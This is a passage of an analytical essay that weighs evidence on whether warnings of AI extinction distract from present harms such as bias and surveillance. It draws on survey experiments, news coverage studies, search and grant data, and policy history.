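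She offers much less evidence for the third step. Stories about extinction might displace stories about tax or football instead of stories about biased algorithms. They might even draw attention to present harms by making people curious about AI in general. Extinction may also be more likely to crowd out present harms in a committee with limited time for hearings than among readers, who can easily worry about both.

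### An experiment with headlines

The best evidence about the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

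Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, presenting AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed their ratings of "capability" (how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it), "likelihood" (how probable the outcome was within ten years) and "impact" (how significant it would be if it happened). The P values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

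| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
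| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI capable of existential harm. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks also rose, though only one of those increases was significant. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in the second study, as Whittaker would predict, and narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce that fall. Judging by its unadjusted P value of 0.45, the true change was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a small drop is possible but a drop of 0.42 is unlikely. Participants in the third study also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as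 more likely.

The paper's title is slightly stronger than these results. Hoes put it better in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. On the safety side, the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the paper as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is hardly an ally of the advocates, since she described their fear as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. But she and Gilardi tested only part of the distraction claim.

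An experiment in which people spend a few minutes reading five headlines can't show the effect of years of coverage. By 2024, all the participants, including the control group, had lived through a year of extinction stories, so any lasting effect of that coverage was already present in their answers. The experiment also added headlines without removing any, whereas in a newspaper an article about extinction may replace one about surveillance. The closest comparison to that would be between the participants who read about extinction and those who read about immediate harms.

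The ratings measure what participants believe, not what they prioritize. Someone could still think biased hiring software is a serious problem while spending all their spare time campaigning against superintelligence. In some of the studies, Hoes and Gilardi also measured willingness to sign a petition and support for AI policies, but they judged the distraction hypothesis on the three ratings. The participants also weren't deciding what a parliament should debate.

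Some people who want the public to take AI safety seriously worry that warnings of extinction have too little effect. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction can't have taken up much of the public's concern, at least before the hacks of 2026.

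### What newspapers cover

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) ranks the AI risks that news media in 27 countries reported. Societal risks came first, followed by risks to legal rights, cognitive risks, content safety, existential risks and environmental risks. Existential risks were a "small but not entirely insignificant" part of the coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also finds that the press concentrates on other risks, mainly socioeconomic and environmental ones, and that the emphasis varies between countries. Environmental risks come last in the first study but are in the leading category in the second, presumably because the second groups them with socioeconomic risks, so the exact order shouldn't be given much weight.

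Both studies make it hard to believe that extinction dominated the news about AI. They are weaker evidence about whether it displaced coverage of present harms, because a small share of articles could still include many front-page stories, and a count can't show what editors would have run instead. Both studies also predate September 2026, when Coxon's resignation made extinction a leading story.

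### Laws, searches, followers and grants

The evidence on legislators and funders is only observational. An analysis from late 2023 looked for signs of displacement in new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. Its author, who works in AI governance, discloses being closer to the safety side and describes each of the five kinds of evidence as weak on its own. Warnings of extinction had become prominent only that spring, so the data cover just a few months of their possible effects.

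The most important American policy of those months was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against discrimination by AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. But legislators can introduce a bill with little effort, and a president can issue an executive order without competing for the Senate's time. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

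Britain's AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, is better evidence for Whittaker's argument. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better places to address present harms. That division is reasonable if those processes get as much of ministers' time, but the organisers didn't show that they do.

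The search data are the most detailed. The analysis estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, including Whittaker, Gebru and "algorithmic bias", after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Searches rose for the Algorithmic Justice League and for Emily Bender, a linguist who criticises AI hype, and fell for "copyright" and "AI ethics". All four effects were modest. The estimates are valid only if no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, which is a strong assumption for the year after ChatGPT's release.

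Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who debunks inflated claims about AI, all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time of the warnings or soon after. Their new followers didn't necessarily hear more about present harms. Most of Whittaker's interview with Fast Company is about Hinton. Critics can gain a larger audience during an extinction scare but spend much of their time with that audience discussing the scare.

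Grants to critics of present harms grew. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021, so its annual support nearly quadrupled. DAIR, Gebru's institute, also received more per year than before. But foundations often plan grants months ahead, so these grants may reflect what Ford thought before talk of extinction became common. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying when they would spend it.

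Far more money has since gone to AI safety, but little of it would likely have gone to AI ethics otherwise. Coefficient Giving funds both AI safety and malaria vaccines, so people at risk of malaria may have more reason than Gebru to complain that AI safety is a distraction.

The comparison with environmentalism is the weakest part of the argument. Concern about climate change doesn't seem to have stopped rich countries from reducing air pollution, and the share of deaths caused by air pollution there has fallen over the past three decades. But without that concern, the share might still have fallen, perhaps faster. Rich countries had also made progress on air pollution before they began to worry much about the climate, whereas governments are confronting AI's present and possible future harms at the same time.

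### A philosophical assessment

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

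They find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives in many industries already had plenty of influence over policy, and they usually play risks down. Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk.

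They also deny that attention to one risk must come at the expense of the other, since regulating today's systems may make later ones safer. For example, Whittaker told Context that she sees promise in privacy laws that limit how much data companies can collect. Those laws would deprive developers of material for ever more powerful models, so people who fear superintelligence could support them too.

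Other parts of their case are weaker. SB 1047 is a poor example of legislators avoiding distraction, because a vetoed bill can take up as much committee time as one that becomes law. Their claim that attention to present harms has held up relies heavily on the 2023 analysis, so the two works shouldn't count as independent support. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute.

They concede that there could be "some" distraction. For example, a regulator concerned about present harms might make companies remove biased and toxic material from their training data, while one who feared extinction might think this useless. A government with a single budget might have to choose between the two.

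### Crowded agendas

The critics' strongest reply is that parliaments and newsrooms have limited agendas, even if private concern is not limited. Blake Richards and three co-authors made a version of this point in *Noema* magazine in 2023, arguing that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. A Senate committee could spend its only AI hearing of the month on superintelligence even if every senator cared as much about discrimination as before. Whittaker could therefore be right about Congress even if Hoes and Gilardi's findings are entirely correct.

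*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, notes that the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament had all discussed extinction by late 2023. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The same article argues that a focus on immediate harms doesn't adequately capture the prospects for the global South either, so removing extinction from the agenda wouldn't necessarily help the people with the least say over it.

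Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the strongest recent claim about politics in *AI going rogue?*, where they write that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already "creating political lock-in effects" and that resources spent on one possible future can't be spent on another problem. Their evidence for lock-in is a list of examples, including von der Leyen's speech, the appointment of Bengio to chair a working group on the European Union's code of practice for AI, and SB 1047. A speech and an appointment don't commit anyone to much, and the bill failed. They also say that the ties between Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. This is odd in Andreessen's case, because he has campaigned against the people who warn of existential risk.

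Bareis and colleagues studied scholarship rather than politics. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that hardly any discussed who owns the technology, or the chips, money and political conditions it depends on. Whittaker thinks talk of extinction distracts people from these subjects, so the finding supports her about this literature. But Bareis and colleagues searched for papers about existential risk, and they acknowledge that critics seem to publish elsewhere. Legislators who read only these 81 papers would get a distorted view of AI, but few are likely to have read any of them.

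Legislative records would provide direct evidence. Researchers could code each hearing and bill on AI by subject, and check whether work on discrimination, surveillance and labour fell when attention to extinction surged in mid-2023 and again in September 2026. The second surge would be the better test, because Sanders, Murphy and others took up the warnings within days. Even a clear fall might not be due to the warnings, because the hacks of summer 2026 were themselves a present harm, and hearings about them could reasonably have taken time from other subjects.

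Such a count still couldn't show that legislators had their priorities wrong. Hinton said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own, and Whittaker replied that present harms are existential for the people who suffer them. Anyone who calls a warning a distraction assumes that it matters less than what it displaces, so this charge, like the charge of moral panic, depends on how likely extinction is.
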